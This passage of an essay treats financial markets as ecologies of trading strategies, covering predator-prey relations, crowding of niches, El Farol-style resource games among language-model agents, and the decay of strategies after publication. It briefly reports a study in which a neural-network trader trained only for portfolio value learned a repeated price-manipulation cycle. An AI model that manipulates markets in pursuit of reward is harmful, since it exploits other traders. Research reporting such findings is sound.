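The model suggests a reason for the switch, though Scholl and colleagues do not trace it through individual trades. Trend followers can help value investors by pushing the price away from the stock's worth, which lets value investors buy more cheaply and sell for more. They can also hurt value investors by joining price movements that value investors have started, which makes the rest of what value investors want to buy more expensive. The bargains probably matter more when value investors have little capital, because prices then stray far from the stock's worth. When value investors have most of the capital, they keep the price close to their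 estimate, which leaves few bargains, and their large orders create trends for others to follow.

In the simplest formula with this property, the benefit is a constant $b$ and the damage is $kV$, where $V$ is the value investors' share of the capital. The net effect, $b - kV$, is positive when $V$ is below $b/k$ and negative when it is above. A straight line between the two measured values, +22.4 and −1.89, crosses zero when value investors hold about 53 per cent of the capital.

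The mix in the second table is only barely predatory. The harm to value investors is a twelfth of the benefit they got at the equilibrium, and the tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how far to trust the sign of such a small entry. The mutualism is uncertain for a different reason. Shares of capital add up to one, so if trend followers gain share, someone else must lose it, and the definition doesn't specify who. If value investors lose it, part of their higher return may come simply from crowding each other less.

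### Food webs without a bottom

Ecologists estimate interactions between species by making small disturbances near an equilibrium, or by removing one species entirely and observing the rest, as *Inferring interactions in multispecies communities* describes. Scholl and colleagues did the equivalent of removal for trading strategies by comparing each strategy's return with what it would earn if another strategy had no capital. They counted any drop in return as dependence on the missing strategy.

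From these dependences they calculated trophic levels, which measure how far up the food chain a species is. Grass is at level 1, zebras that eat grass are at level 2 and lions that eat zebras are at level 3. The general formula is

$$T_i = 1+\sum_j A_{ij}T_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s diet that comes from $j$. An animal that ate half grass and half zebra would be at level $1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$.

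At the equilibrium, noise traders are at level 1 of the food chain, value investors at level 2 and trend followers at level 3. Value investors profit from the mistakes of noise traders, and trend followers profit from the predictable price movements that value investors cause. The food chain shows only who benefits, so a strategy does not necessarily harm the one below it. Zebras harm the grass they eat, but in the first table noise traders gain slightly when value investors grow.

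The food chain can also become a loop. When trend followers hold 80 per cent of the capital, value investors 15 per cent and noise traders 5 per cent, value investors still exploit noise traders and trend followers still exploit value investors, but noise traders also exploit trend followers, who make the price swing widely. Trophic levels then no longer exist. A strategy that feeds on only one other sits one level above it, so if every strategy in the loop did this, each would have to be three levels above itself, which is impossible.

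Such circles also form in less extreme mixes. In long simulations, the market spent most of its time in mixes where the food web either had the same order as at equilibrium or formed a circle, so there was often no top predator.

### Noise and bursts of volatility

With reinvestment, the strategies' shares of capital change over time. Averaged over many runs, most starting mixes drift towards the equilibrium. In individual runs, luck in the three strategies' returns far outweighs this drift, and after 200 simulated years the shares were often more than 20 per cent away from the equilibrium. Some changes took more than a century, partly because it takes so long to tell a better strategy from a lucky one.

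Scholl and colleagues varied the reinvestment rate, which measures how strongly investors react to profits, from 0.1 to 3, and the market approached its long-run pattern at roughly the same pace. At a rate of 5, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach substantially.

This wandering can make prices volatile. Volatility is low and nearly constant over a wide range of mixes, then rises sharply past a boundary. When a run drifts across the boundary, prices swing violently until it drifts back. The worst swings came when value investors had just lost a lot of capital and trend followers had plenty.

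Scholl and colleagues tested how well capital shares account for such episodes, using 50,397 daily observations from a single run of about 200 years. The shares explained 79 per cent of the variation in volatility ($R^2 = 0.79$) but only 33 per cent of the variation in mispricing, the gap between the price and the stock's fundamental value. Volatility and mispricing both tended to be higher when trend followers had more capital and lower when value investors had more.

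They call the predictions very good, which seems generous for mispricing, where two thirds of the variation is unexplained. They also tested the formula on the same run they fitted it to, so we don't know how well it would predict another run. The influence probably runs both ways, because a sudden fall in price can wipe out much of the value investors' leveraged position on the same day that it raises volatility.

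### Replications and larger models

In *Towards Evology* (2022), Vie, Scholl and colleagues rebuilt the model with the same three strategies and more realistic flows of money into and out of funds. They started it from 500 different mixes, ran each ten times for 150 simulated years, and again found that returns depended strongly on who held the capital. But the final shares were very different. From most starting points, value investors ended up with about 70 per cent of the capital and noise traders with 5 to 20 per cent. If trend followers started with a very large share, they drove the others out early.

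Scholl and Farmer, two of the four people who built the new model, had also worked on the original, so the new model is not an independent replication. It supports density dependence but gives little reason to trust any particular equilibrium. Modest changes in the rules may have affected the results. For instance, noise traders who see no reason to prefer either asset put half their money in the stock in the original model but hold only cash in the new one.

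Adding strategies can also make the market less stable. In a supplementary experiment, Scholl and colleagues added a fourth strategy that chooses its bets to maximise long-run growth. In theory such a strategy should survive well, and it usually did. But after a long rise in prices it sometimes borrowed so much that a sudden fall bankrupted it, and the market as a whole was more prone to failures than it was without the fourth strategy.

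Vié and Farmer (2023), in a sequel also called *Towards Evology*, extended the model to 21 stocks and added index funds, foreign funds and households. They report that prices were far too high because all the money in the market went into only 21 stocks, that households' random trading had too much influence, and that the model lacked pension funds and hedge funds. They did not estimate a community matrix, so we can't tell from this version whether predators and prey still change places.

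*Forecasting and trading strategies in a market ecology*, a doctoral thesis (Vié, 2024), simulated 6,000 real funds trading the stocks of the Russell 3,000 index. On data it had not seen, the model predicted whether a stock would beat the average in the next quarter with up to 53 per cent accuracy. That is slightly better than a coin toss, but it can be worth money across many stocks. The result shows that knowing funds' styles helps a little in forecasting prices, but it isn't a test of whether relations between those styles reverse.

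The extension closest to AI agents is *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a market with 20 types of trader. Some follow fixed rules, some use neural networks to forecast prices, some learn by trial and error, and some are language-model agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Successful types spread, random experimentation keeps reviving others, and shocks disturb the mix of types. After unexpected good news, a type that had dominated shrank as several others grew. After bad news, language-model agents came to dominate. When Zou and colleagues removed the experimentation, two types quickly took over.

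They conclude that a strategy can dominate, collapse or form a coalition depending on its competitors. The evidence for coalitions is weaker than the evidence for changing dominance, because they count strategies as cooperating when their fortunes rise and fall together. Two trend followers could easily count as cooperating by this measure while each lowers the other's profits.

However, Zou and colleagues also found that the overall statistics of returns hardly changed when they varied the number of agents from 60 to 120. In a rising market, excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are, was 3.16 with 60 agents and 3.14 with 120. A population can therefore double with little change in its overall behaviour, at least when the new agents belong to the same 20 types. But statistics for the whole market could stay the same even if particular pairs of strategies switched from helping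 to harming each other.

### The search for predator-prey cycles

The two tables show why Scholl and colleagues found that simple Lotka-Volterra equations fit their market poorly. The equations need one constant for the effect of trend followers on value investors. A constant measured at the equilibrium would be +22.4 per cent, which would predict a large benefit to value investors where they in fact have a small loss. Scholl and colleagues left open whether markets have predator-prey cycles. In the run they examined closely, the capital of value investors and trend followers mostly rose and fell together, whereas in the classic cycle the predators peak after the prey.

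Several other models do oscillate, but most produce cycles in prices. In Solomon and Levy's simulated market, traders who all remember the last $k$ returns cause booms and crashes that repeat about every $2k$ steps. They buy once they have forgotten the last crash, and a small fall is enough to make them sell once they have forgotten the last boom. With two memory lengths, the two groups of traders can take turns controlling the cycle. With three (10, 141 and 256 returns), still far fewer strategies than a real market has, the regular cycles disappeared and prices became very hard to predict.

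The Chiarella model is a standard model of value investors and trend followers. Without noise, its price either settles at fundamental value or oscillates around it, as *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model* (2025) explains. The model in *A Microeconomic Finance Model with a Multi-Asset Market and a Multi-Investor Heterogeneous Groups* (2026) comes closer to an ecological cycle, because capital also moves back and forth between groups of investors. Momentum traders (another name for trend followers) gain while prices rise and lose when they fall, and value investors gain when prices return to normal. The cycle appears only in the model's unstable regime, and the model leaves out noise, which dominated the simulations of Scholl and colleagues.

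*Predator-Prey Model for Stock Market Fluctuations* (Montero, 2008) also produces large oscillations in the number of investors who share an opinion, but its rule for how investors change their minds is taken from a predator-prey model. The result shows what prices would look like if opinions followed such a cycle, but does not establish whether opinions do follow one.

A trading cycle can look predatory without depending on any prey. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put one large trader, controlled by a small neural network, among 20,000 small traders who follow recent prices. They trained the network only to increase the value of the trader's portfolio. It learned to buy up stock, push the price higher, sell gradually and start again. It went through this cycle 8 to 11 times in 2,000 trading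 days, with an average total return of 38 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues then removed the small traders from a simplified version of this market. The price went on oscillating almost exactly as before, with an amplitude of 2.17 per cent instead of 2.27. So the cycle comes from how the large trader responds to its own holdings and to the price. It also depends on how orders move prices. The cycle sustained itself when price impact grew with the square root of order size, but disappeared when impact was proportional to order size, as in Farmer's model.

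Farmer suggests borrowing as another cause of cycles. Suppose a bank decides how much to borrow based on recent volatility. In calm periods it borrows and buys more, which raises prices. When prices fall, it has to sell to reduce its debts, which pushes prices down further. The bank's own risk rule is enough to start this cycle, which again doesn't require any prey.

Markets might also hover at a critical point. The review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) describes how this works in the minority game. When there are few players, predictable patterns survive and attract newcomers, but when there are too many, players lose money and leave. The number of players therefore keeps returning to the border between these two conditions.

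Vie and colleagues point out that in real markets, value funds and funds that buy fast-growing companies have taken turns in the lead since the 1990s, much as populations do in an ecological cycle. They also mention a simpler explanation: growing companies borrow a lot and do better when interest rates are low. Separating the two explanations would require following the capital in each strategy over several full cycles. Regulators could do this, since they potentially have access to every participant's balance sheet. For now, predator-prey cycles in markets are possible in some models but have not been established in data.

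### When "exploitative" describes a mix of agents

Whether an AI agent is cooperative or exploitative can depend on which other agents are present, which makes it harder for testers to sort agents into such types. In the community matrix, an exploitative agent gains from the presence of others, and they lose from its presence. The signs of both effects can change with the mix of agents.

An agent that books computing time early and resells it could harm one population of agents and help another. Among agents that plan ahead, it would take slots they would have booked themselves and charge them more, so they would do better without it. Among agents that all wait until the last minute and then overload the servers, the same agent may be useful. Its prices rise as the busy hour approaches, so some users run their jobs at night instead, and more jobs get done. A tester might therefore call the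 agent exploitative or recommend it, depending on which population they saw.

A small test can mislead in the same way if its mix of agents differs from the mix in use. In the game between stronger and weaker language models described earlier, the stronger players lost their advantage when there were more of them. The results of Zou and colleagues suggest that the number of agents matters less if the mix stays the same. Even then, the resource they share has to grow with the population. If ten times as many agents of the same kinds share the same servers, each has on average a tenth of the capacity.

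The mix is also likely to change. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, notes that successful strategies attract imitators, who change the market and can make the original strategy unprofitable. Operators are most likely to copy the agents that do well in tests, so those agents may soon be working in a population quite unlike the test population.

Only one of the nine entries in the community matrix changed sign between the two mixes that Scholl and colleagues report. In both mixes, each of the three strategies harmed itself by growing. If AI agents are similar, a test's finding that agents of one type get in each other's way is more likely to hold in other mixes than a finding that one type exploits another.

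## Crowding: many agents in one niche

Crowding depends on both how much capital there is and who owns it. Several traders who each maximise their own profit use up more of a niche than a single owner would.

### What N independent traders leave

Suppose a price tends to rise by a fraction $\pi$ between one step and the next. Each of $N$ traders buys just before the rise and sells just after it. If trader $i$ buys an amount $c_i$ and they all buy $C$ together, their sales push the selling price down by $C/\lambda$ under Farmer's price rule. Trader $i$ therefore earns

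$$g_i=\left(\pi-\frac{C}{\lambda}\right)c_i$$

Each trader picks the most profitable $c_i$ and takes the others' amounts as given. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi-\frac{C}{\lambda}=\frac{c_i}{\lambda}$$

So a trader stops buying when the return that is left equals the price change their own order causes. The left-hand side is the same for everyone, which means they all buy the same amount $c$. Then $C = Nc$, and

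$$\text{return left}=\frac{\pi}{N+1},\qquad \text{total profit}=\frac{N\lambda\pi^2}{(N+1)^2}$$

A lone trader earns $\lambda\pi^2/4$, so $N$ traders together earn $4N/(N+1)^2$ of that. For a rise of 1 per cent and a liquidity of 100 million dollars:

| Traders | Each buys | Return left | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0.5% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $200,000 | 0.2% | $400 | $1,600 |
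| 9 | $100,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $900 |

Total profit falls to 64 per cent of a lone trader's profit with four traders and to 36 per cent with nine. Farmer solves the same problem but gives the return left as $\pi/N$. That must be a slip, because it implies that a lone trader leaves the whole rise untouched, and Farmer has just shown that a lone trader leaves half. Even with this corrected, the opportunity disappears with enough independent traders, as Farmer concludes. With nine traders, most of the rise happens one step earlier, because their purchases push the price up by 0.9 per cent.

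The four traders would do better if they bought only 500,000 dollars' worth between them, as a lone trader would. Each would buy 125,000 dollars' worth and earn 625 dollars instead of 400. But if three of them keep to that amount, the fourth does best by buying 312,500 dollars' worth, which earns it about 977 dollars and cuts the others' earnings to about 391 each. Farmer compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Whether learning agents could jointly limit their purchases without an agreement depends on how far ahead they plan.

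$N$ is the number of independent decisions about how much to trade, which can differ greatly from the number of agents. An operator who runs a thousand agents on one pattern and caps their combined capital counts as one trader in this formula. If each agent instead maximises the profit of its own account, $N$ is a thousand, and the operator collects 0.4 per cent of the profit the pattern could have yielded.

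The exact fractions depend on the price rule. If price impact grows with the square root of the combined order, as the Tokyo data suggest for large orders, $N$ traders leave $1/(2N+1)$ of the rise by the same calculation. A lone trader leaves a third and four traders leave a ninth, so crowding sets in with fewer traders.

Crowding needs only a limited source of gain and several parties who draw on it separately. The derivation doesn't involve reinvestment, inheritance or new strategies, so crowding can reduce AI agents' gains on their first day, before anyone has copied or withdrawn any of them.

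### A forecast that defeats itself

The traders in this calculation settle on the right size only if each knows roughly what the others will do. The El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, removes that knowledge. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) analyses a version in which 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't overcrowded. Each person decides separately and knows only how many people came in earlier weeks.

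No forecast that everyone shares can be right. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains that the situation forces people's expectations to diverge.

Everyone can still follow the same rule if the rule is random. If each person goes with a probability of 60 per cent, average attendance is 60, though more than 60 people turn up on about 46 per cent of nights. Arthur's simulated customers instead had several simple ways each to forecast attendance, such as last week's figure or a recent average, and used whichever had worked best. Attendance fluctuated around 60 because the customers relied on different forecasts.

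*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that the minority game is the same problem with the capacity set to half the players. Players see which side won in each of the last $m$ rounds, so there are $2^m$ possible histories. A strategy assigns a side to each history. With three rounds of memory, there are 8 histories and $2^8 = 256$ strategies. Each player holds a few of these and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

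Coordination depends on the number of possible histories relative to the number of players. Adding players to a small group uses up its predictable patterns and makes the two sides more even, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026). But once there are too many players for the available histories, many of them hold nearly the same strategy and move together, and the group can do worse than if everyone tossed a coin.

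A formula shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Volatility here is the variance of the gap between the two sides, divided by the number of players. If the choices of every pair of players have a correlation of $\rho$, and each side is equally popular on average, then

$$\text{volatility}=1+(N-1)\rho$$

Coin-tossers have a correlation of $\rho = 0$ and a volatility of 1. In the pilot by Chong and colleagues, a group of eleven Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents also had a volatility of 1.00. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, and these agents lost an average of 0.26 points per round, about what eleven coin-tossers would lose. Eleven copies of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, losing an average of 0.40 points per round, with a correlation of 0.16 and a volatility of 2.59.

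With 1,001 players, a correlation of 0.16 would give a volatility of 161. We don't know whether the correlation would stay that high in a larger group, but even a correlation of 0.01 would give a volatility of 11. A test with ten agents could easily miss a correlation that would account for most of the volatility in a population of thousands.

### When more elaborate agents did worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for between one and six units of a resource over 500 rounds. In each round, an agent either requested a unit or held back. If the requests fitted within capacity, the agents that had made them gained a point and the rest lost one. If there were too many requests, the agents that had made them lost a point and the rest gained one.

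The agents ran on very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model read the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. A program turned this prediction into a probability that demand would fit within capacity. Each agent also had an adjustable setting that made it follow the forecast or act against it. Johnson compared five populations:

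1. coin-tossers, who requested a unit with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents
2. copies of one model, whose settings adapted to their results
3. different models that always followed their own forecasts
4. different models whose settings adapted
5. the same as the fourth, with an added rule that sorted agents with similar settings into groups, which Johnson calls tribes

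The coin-tossers overloaded the resource least when capacity was below about half the number of agents. The fourth and fifth populations hardly ever overloaded it when capacity was well above half. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

When capacity was scarce, the groups reduced overload because they limited how many agents moved together. Seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one. If each group moves as a block, independently of the others, the variance of demand is proportional to $3^2+3^2+1^2=19$, compared with $7^2=49$ for a single herd. In a population of 15, grouping lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the population, but raised it by about 9 points when capacity was 67 per cent.

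"Increasing intelligence" overstates the change between steps, which add variety, adaptation and grouping while the models stay equally small. The coin-tossers also have an advantage that is not apparent from the title, because their probability already includes the ratio of capacity to agents, which the models are not given.

Arithmetic explains much of the crossover. If seven agents each make a request half the time, they overload a resource with a capacity of one in 94 per cent of rounds and a resource with a capacity of six in fewer than 1 per cent. If each agent instead makes a request with a probability equal to the ratio of capacity to agents, the figures are 26 and 34 per cent. Johnson's fifth population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds at a capacity of one, close to the figure for agents that ignore capacity. Its main fault under scarcity seems to have been making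 too many requests on average, which is easier to fix than a tendency to form tribes.

Johnson also reports that some individuals did very well while the group failed. In the fifth population, at a capacity of one, agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of the time. But an agent wins an overloaded round by not requesting a unit, so one that never requested anything would have won about nine rounds in ten without ever receiving a unit.

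So the experiment supports only the limited claim that agents that adapt to each other can do worse than a well-tuned random rule when a resource is scarce. The comparison between the two Gemini models, though small, is better evidence about the effect of capability itself. The overload that Mori and Johnson found among larger commercial models supports the same conclusion, but less clearly.

A language-model version of El Farol with no scores had a milder outcome. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move, send messages to others nearby and keep short notes. They had no assigned task, but agents inside the bar could see in their instructions whether it was comfortable or, with 12 or more agents present, too crowded.

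In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were on 76.5 per cent of steps when it was comfortable and on 42.4 per cent when it was crowded. Crowding therefore drove agents out even though it carried no penalty. Takata and colleagues attribute the slight excess to social preferences that the model learned from human writing. That is plausible, since the agents' messages were full of invitations and cheerful remarks. But the simulation had no payoff, so nobody can say whether the excess left the agents worse off.

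### One agent for each user or one for all

A single agent that serves every user is like a lone trader in a niche. If it takes too much for one user, another of its users loses. Paliskara and colleagues compared such agents with teams in which each user has a separate agent, and the teams did worse in all four settings. This is partly Farmer's result in another form.

The merge queue is the closest example of crowding. Four programmers each want a fix added to shared code before a deadline, and there isn't time for all four. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents delivered 81 per cent of the value of the best possible plan, while a single agent delivered 92 per cent. Among pairs of fixes that got through, single agents put the more valuable one first at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 49 per cent for teams. Teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value when every agent knew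 the priority order and a team leader announced at the start which fix to drop.

The teams in the token-budget setting used too little of their niche, whereas Farmer's traders use too much, so a formula for overuse cannot predict the teams' inactivity. Many agents in the larger teams never started a job, and Opus 5 teams that could not exchange messages achieved only 7 per cent of the best result.

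At the clinic, the agents' habits mattered more than the shortage of appointments. Each urgent patient needed an appointment on a day that was already full, so someone with a routine appointment had to move. Opus 5 teams often booked the urgent patient for a later day. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers and to finish booking before ending the call. The calendar was just as full, but the teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent without those instructions.

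Scarcity made coordination necessary in all these settings, but the losses had several causes. Farmer's general lesson that separate decision-makers have no reason to count the losses they impose on each other still applies, but the fraction $1/(N+1)$ does not, because it depends on every order moving the price and on agents choosing their size well.

### Can copies find separate niches?

Species that compete for one food can often coexist if they specialise in different foods. Agents could escape crowding in the same way, and they needn't be better at anything to benefit.

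*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring. Two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the same documents, they make the same mistakes and compete for the same people, and 69 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73 per cent for both firms.

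Copies of one model may struggle to divide the work like this. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another copy of the same model. The copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of people. When rewarded for matching, the copies matched 72 per cent of the time and pairs of people 31 per cent.

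The models did respond to the reward, and their written reasoning often included the right idea, to pick something obscure, but two copies can easily think of the same obscure city. Pairs of different models matched less often, and so did copies with different personas. Having the model list many answers and then pick one at random also helped. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself made little difference.

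Some newer models do better in two-player games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games without communication. On its scale, 0 is the result of independent random play at equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. In the game that rewards different choices, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept choosing the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies with identical inputs cannot average above 0 in this game, so their inputs must have differed, perhaps because they were listed as players 1 and 2. The paper did not test the strongest models in teams of four or more, where the smaller models did much worse.

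In the server experiments of Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents compete for six places on one server and two on the other. This setup makes it possible to separate the harm caused by the agents' similarity from the harm caused by their self-interest.

| How the agents choose | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|
| someone assigns them to servers | 8.00 |
| independently, with the common probability that is best for the group | 7.40 |
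| independently, with the equilibrium probability for agents that each want their own job done | 7.29 |
| all choose the larger server, as copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 did | 6.00 |

Self-interest accounts for a loss of about a tenth of a job here, and similarity for another 1.3. In Farmer's calculation, self-interest causes the whole loss, and variety among the traders would not remove it as long as they exploit the same pattern. Fixing the crowding caused by self-interest requires a limit on total use, while fixing the crowding caused by similarity only requires that agents differ in some way.

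Giving each agent its own random number can reduce crowding. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each copy of GPT-6.1 Sol a separate, unexplained random number, the average number of completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25. When all nine copies received the same number, it fell to 5.12. The share of requests that went to each server was almost identical in both conditions, so the gain came from differences within each group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved to 7.25 with separate numbers, but every copy of Haiku kept choosing the larger server. Similarity does no harm when there is room for every agent. With six jobs instead of nine, or with a second chance to submit, Haiku's unanimous choices wasted nothing.

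Random numbers spread agents out for only one decision, whereas a specialist stays in its niche because it earns more there than it would elsewhere. There is little evidence that language-model agents specialise by themselves. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by behaviour and found 27 per cent aggressive, 25 per cent conservative and 48 per cent opportunistic, but they had given the agents personalities such as "cautious" and "contrarian", which may account for some of the differences. In Johnson's experiment, groups formed within about 50 rounds, but the agents began with widely different settings and a built-in rule that sorted them.

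The copies of GPT-4o are a better case, because they started with no memories and differed only in name and position. In one run, an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others, and some agents stayed outside until the end. Takata and colleagues observed this behavior in single runs and did not measure whether such roles recur or benefit the agents that take them.

Work on simpler learning programs gives a reason to expect specialisation. Mori and Johnson cite a theoretical result by Whitehead that agents that learn from their own rewards in the El Farol problem split into those that always go to the bar and those that never do. This can happen even if the agents start out identical, because luck in the first few rounds gives them different records and each then repeats what has worked for it.

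Copies of a language model can take that route only if each copy keeps its own record. An operator erases the differences between agents by restoring them all to the same state each morning, or by pooling what they have learned. The operator can also assign the niches without any learning, by telling one agent to read the CVs and the other to read the letters. Agents that belong to different operators have nobody to assign niches among them.

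## How strategies decay and are replaced

Crowding lowers the returns in a niche, which gives traders a reason to look for another. In their review for Foresight, Farmer and Skouras describe the resulting life cycle of a strategy. A trader discovers a predictable pattern in prices and profits from it. The strategy's capital grows as the trader reinvests profits and attracts investors. Others find the same pattern or copy the strategy, their combined trading weakens the pattern, and returns fall. Meanwhile, new regulations, new technology and trading itself create other patterns, and capital moves to the strategies that exploit them. This resembles what ecologists call succession, in which one dominant species replaces another.

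Prediction Company measured the decline in this cycle for its own version of pairs trading. Each day the program predicted how about 1,000 stocks would move over the next two weeks relative to their industries. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes fell from about 15 per cent in 1975 to about 5 per cent in 1998, when the strategy was still quite profitable. The number of funds trading this way grew from a handful in 1990 to thousands by 2007.

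Overfitting cannot explain this decline, although a rule tuned too closely to old data also does worse later. The company developed the rule on data from 1991 to 1998 and obtained the earlier data afterwards. Overfitting would have made the rule do best in the 1990s, but the rule did best in the 1970s.

Another of the company's signals, based on information that became public after a regulatory change, grew stronger over the decade from 1983. Its correlation with later prices rose from a low level to about 5 per cent. Farmer and Skouras suspect that other investors had begun to trade on the information but did it badly, which created a pattern that more sophisticated traders could exploit. Profits fell only in the following decade, as more traders learned of the strategy.

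*The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) is a broader evolutionary account that tries to reconcile efficient markets with the evidence that fear and greed drive investors. In it, investors use rules of thumb that suited past conditions and change those rules when they stop working. A market's efficiency therefore depends on who trades in it and how recently conditions changed.

The two accounts overlap but make different predictions about a strategy that has faded. In the life cycle account, returns depend on the capital in the strategy, so they should recover only if competitors leave or the pattern grows stronger. Lo's hypothesis makes returns depend on the whole environment, so a strategy can fade and recover several times as conditions change, even if its capital stays the same. The hypothesis is therefore harder to refute, because almost any recovery fits some change in the environment.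 A fair test would need figures for the capital in each strategy, but *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023), a presentation at the London School of Economics, described the classification of strategies and their interactions as still at an early stage.

### What happens after publication

Anyone can copy a pattern in stock returns once a journal publishes it, so the publication date roughly marks the start of imitation. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they constructed a hypothetical portfolio by buying the top-ranked fifth of stocks and betting against the bottom-ranked fifth.

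| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| the original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% |
| after the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| after publication | 156 months | 0.26% |

After adjusting for differences between predictors, returns were 26 per cent lower before publication and 58 per cent lower after it than in the original samples.

A rival explanation is that some of these patterns were never real. Researchers who try enough predictors will find some that worked only by luck, and those won't keep working in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the early fall of 26 per cent as the most that luck could explain, because some traders learn of a pattern from drafts and start trading on it before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for imitation.

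Other evidence in their data suggests imitation. After publication, trading increased in the stocks concerned, and short sellers became more active in the stocks that the predictor ranked lowest. Returns were lower where stocks were cheap to trade. A newly published strategy's returns also became more correlated with those of other published strategies and less with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds had started to trade on all the published strategies.

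The timing also suggests that the patterns were not pure luck, because returns due to luck should disappear within months of the end of the sample. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) shows that returns instead took about ten years to halve, and attributes 38 percentage points of that 50 per cent decline to a real fall in expected returns.

But publication may not have caused that fall. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) mechanically built 29,000 strategies from accounting data and kept those with statistically significant returns in the periods that published studies had used. After those periods ended, these strategies earned about as much as the published ones. Traders may have found the patterns without reading the journals, or something else may have reduced both groups' returns. The study also found that strategies whose returns theorists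 explain as a reward for risk declined at least as much as the others. If that explanation were right, the returns should have persisted, because investors would still demand a reward for the risk after the strategies were published.

Newer strategies seem to decay faster. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) finds that, across 72 strategies, the loss in performance after publication grew by about five percentage points with each later publication year. Publication year alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in this loss. Faster imitation would produce this result, but so would researchers testing more patterns before publishing one.

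The newest broad measurement comes from Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, who examined about 200 published strategies. These are the median returns per month, before trading costs:

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| all stocks | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| about the 3,000 largest stocks | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Among larger stocks after 2005, the strategies' results varied barely more than they would have by chance. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real but that investors' trading has largely eliminated them. Because they split every strategy's record at the same date, they cannot separate the effect of publication from that of cheaper electronic trading.

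Decline can also be abrupt. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) follows a short-term trend-following strategy from 1950 to 2025. Its Sharpe ratio, measured over five-year periods, was historically between 1 and 2.5 but has been statistically indistinguishable from zero since 2010. The fastest versions of the strategy declined most.

### Shorter windows, steady profits

A niche can stay profitable despite competition. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 index. When one price moves, the other normally follows a moment later, and a trader who acts in between makes an almost riskless profit. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

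In the earlier calculation of crowding, $N$ traders shared a predictable price rise and left only $1/(N+1)$ of it. Here the fastest trader takes the whole gap, and the next price movement opens another. New competitors therefore shorten the time available to exploit each gap without reducing the profit from it, though their race for speed costs other traders money. The niche survived while faster traders replaced slower ones within it. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught most of these opportunities in 2005 but very few in 2011.

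### Why succession is slow

A better strategy can replace a worse one only as fast as investors can recognise it. Farmer measures a strategy by its annual ratio of return to risk, which for this purpose is the Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a ratio of $S$ accumulates profit in proportion to time, but the part of its result that comes from luck grows only with the square root of time. After $t$ years, its record is therefore on average $S\sqrt{t}$ standard errors better than that of a random trader. An advantage of size $d$ reaches $s$ standard errors after about

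$$t=\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

years. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which investors consider good, takes four years to reach two standard errors. If a new strategy has a ratio only 0.1 higher than an established one, the same test takes 400 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the established strategy's ratio as known. If investors must estimate both ratios from unrelated records, the time needed rises from 400 years to 800. The result is also an average, so even after that many years a good strategy has about an even chance of falling short of two standard errors.

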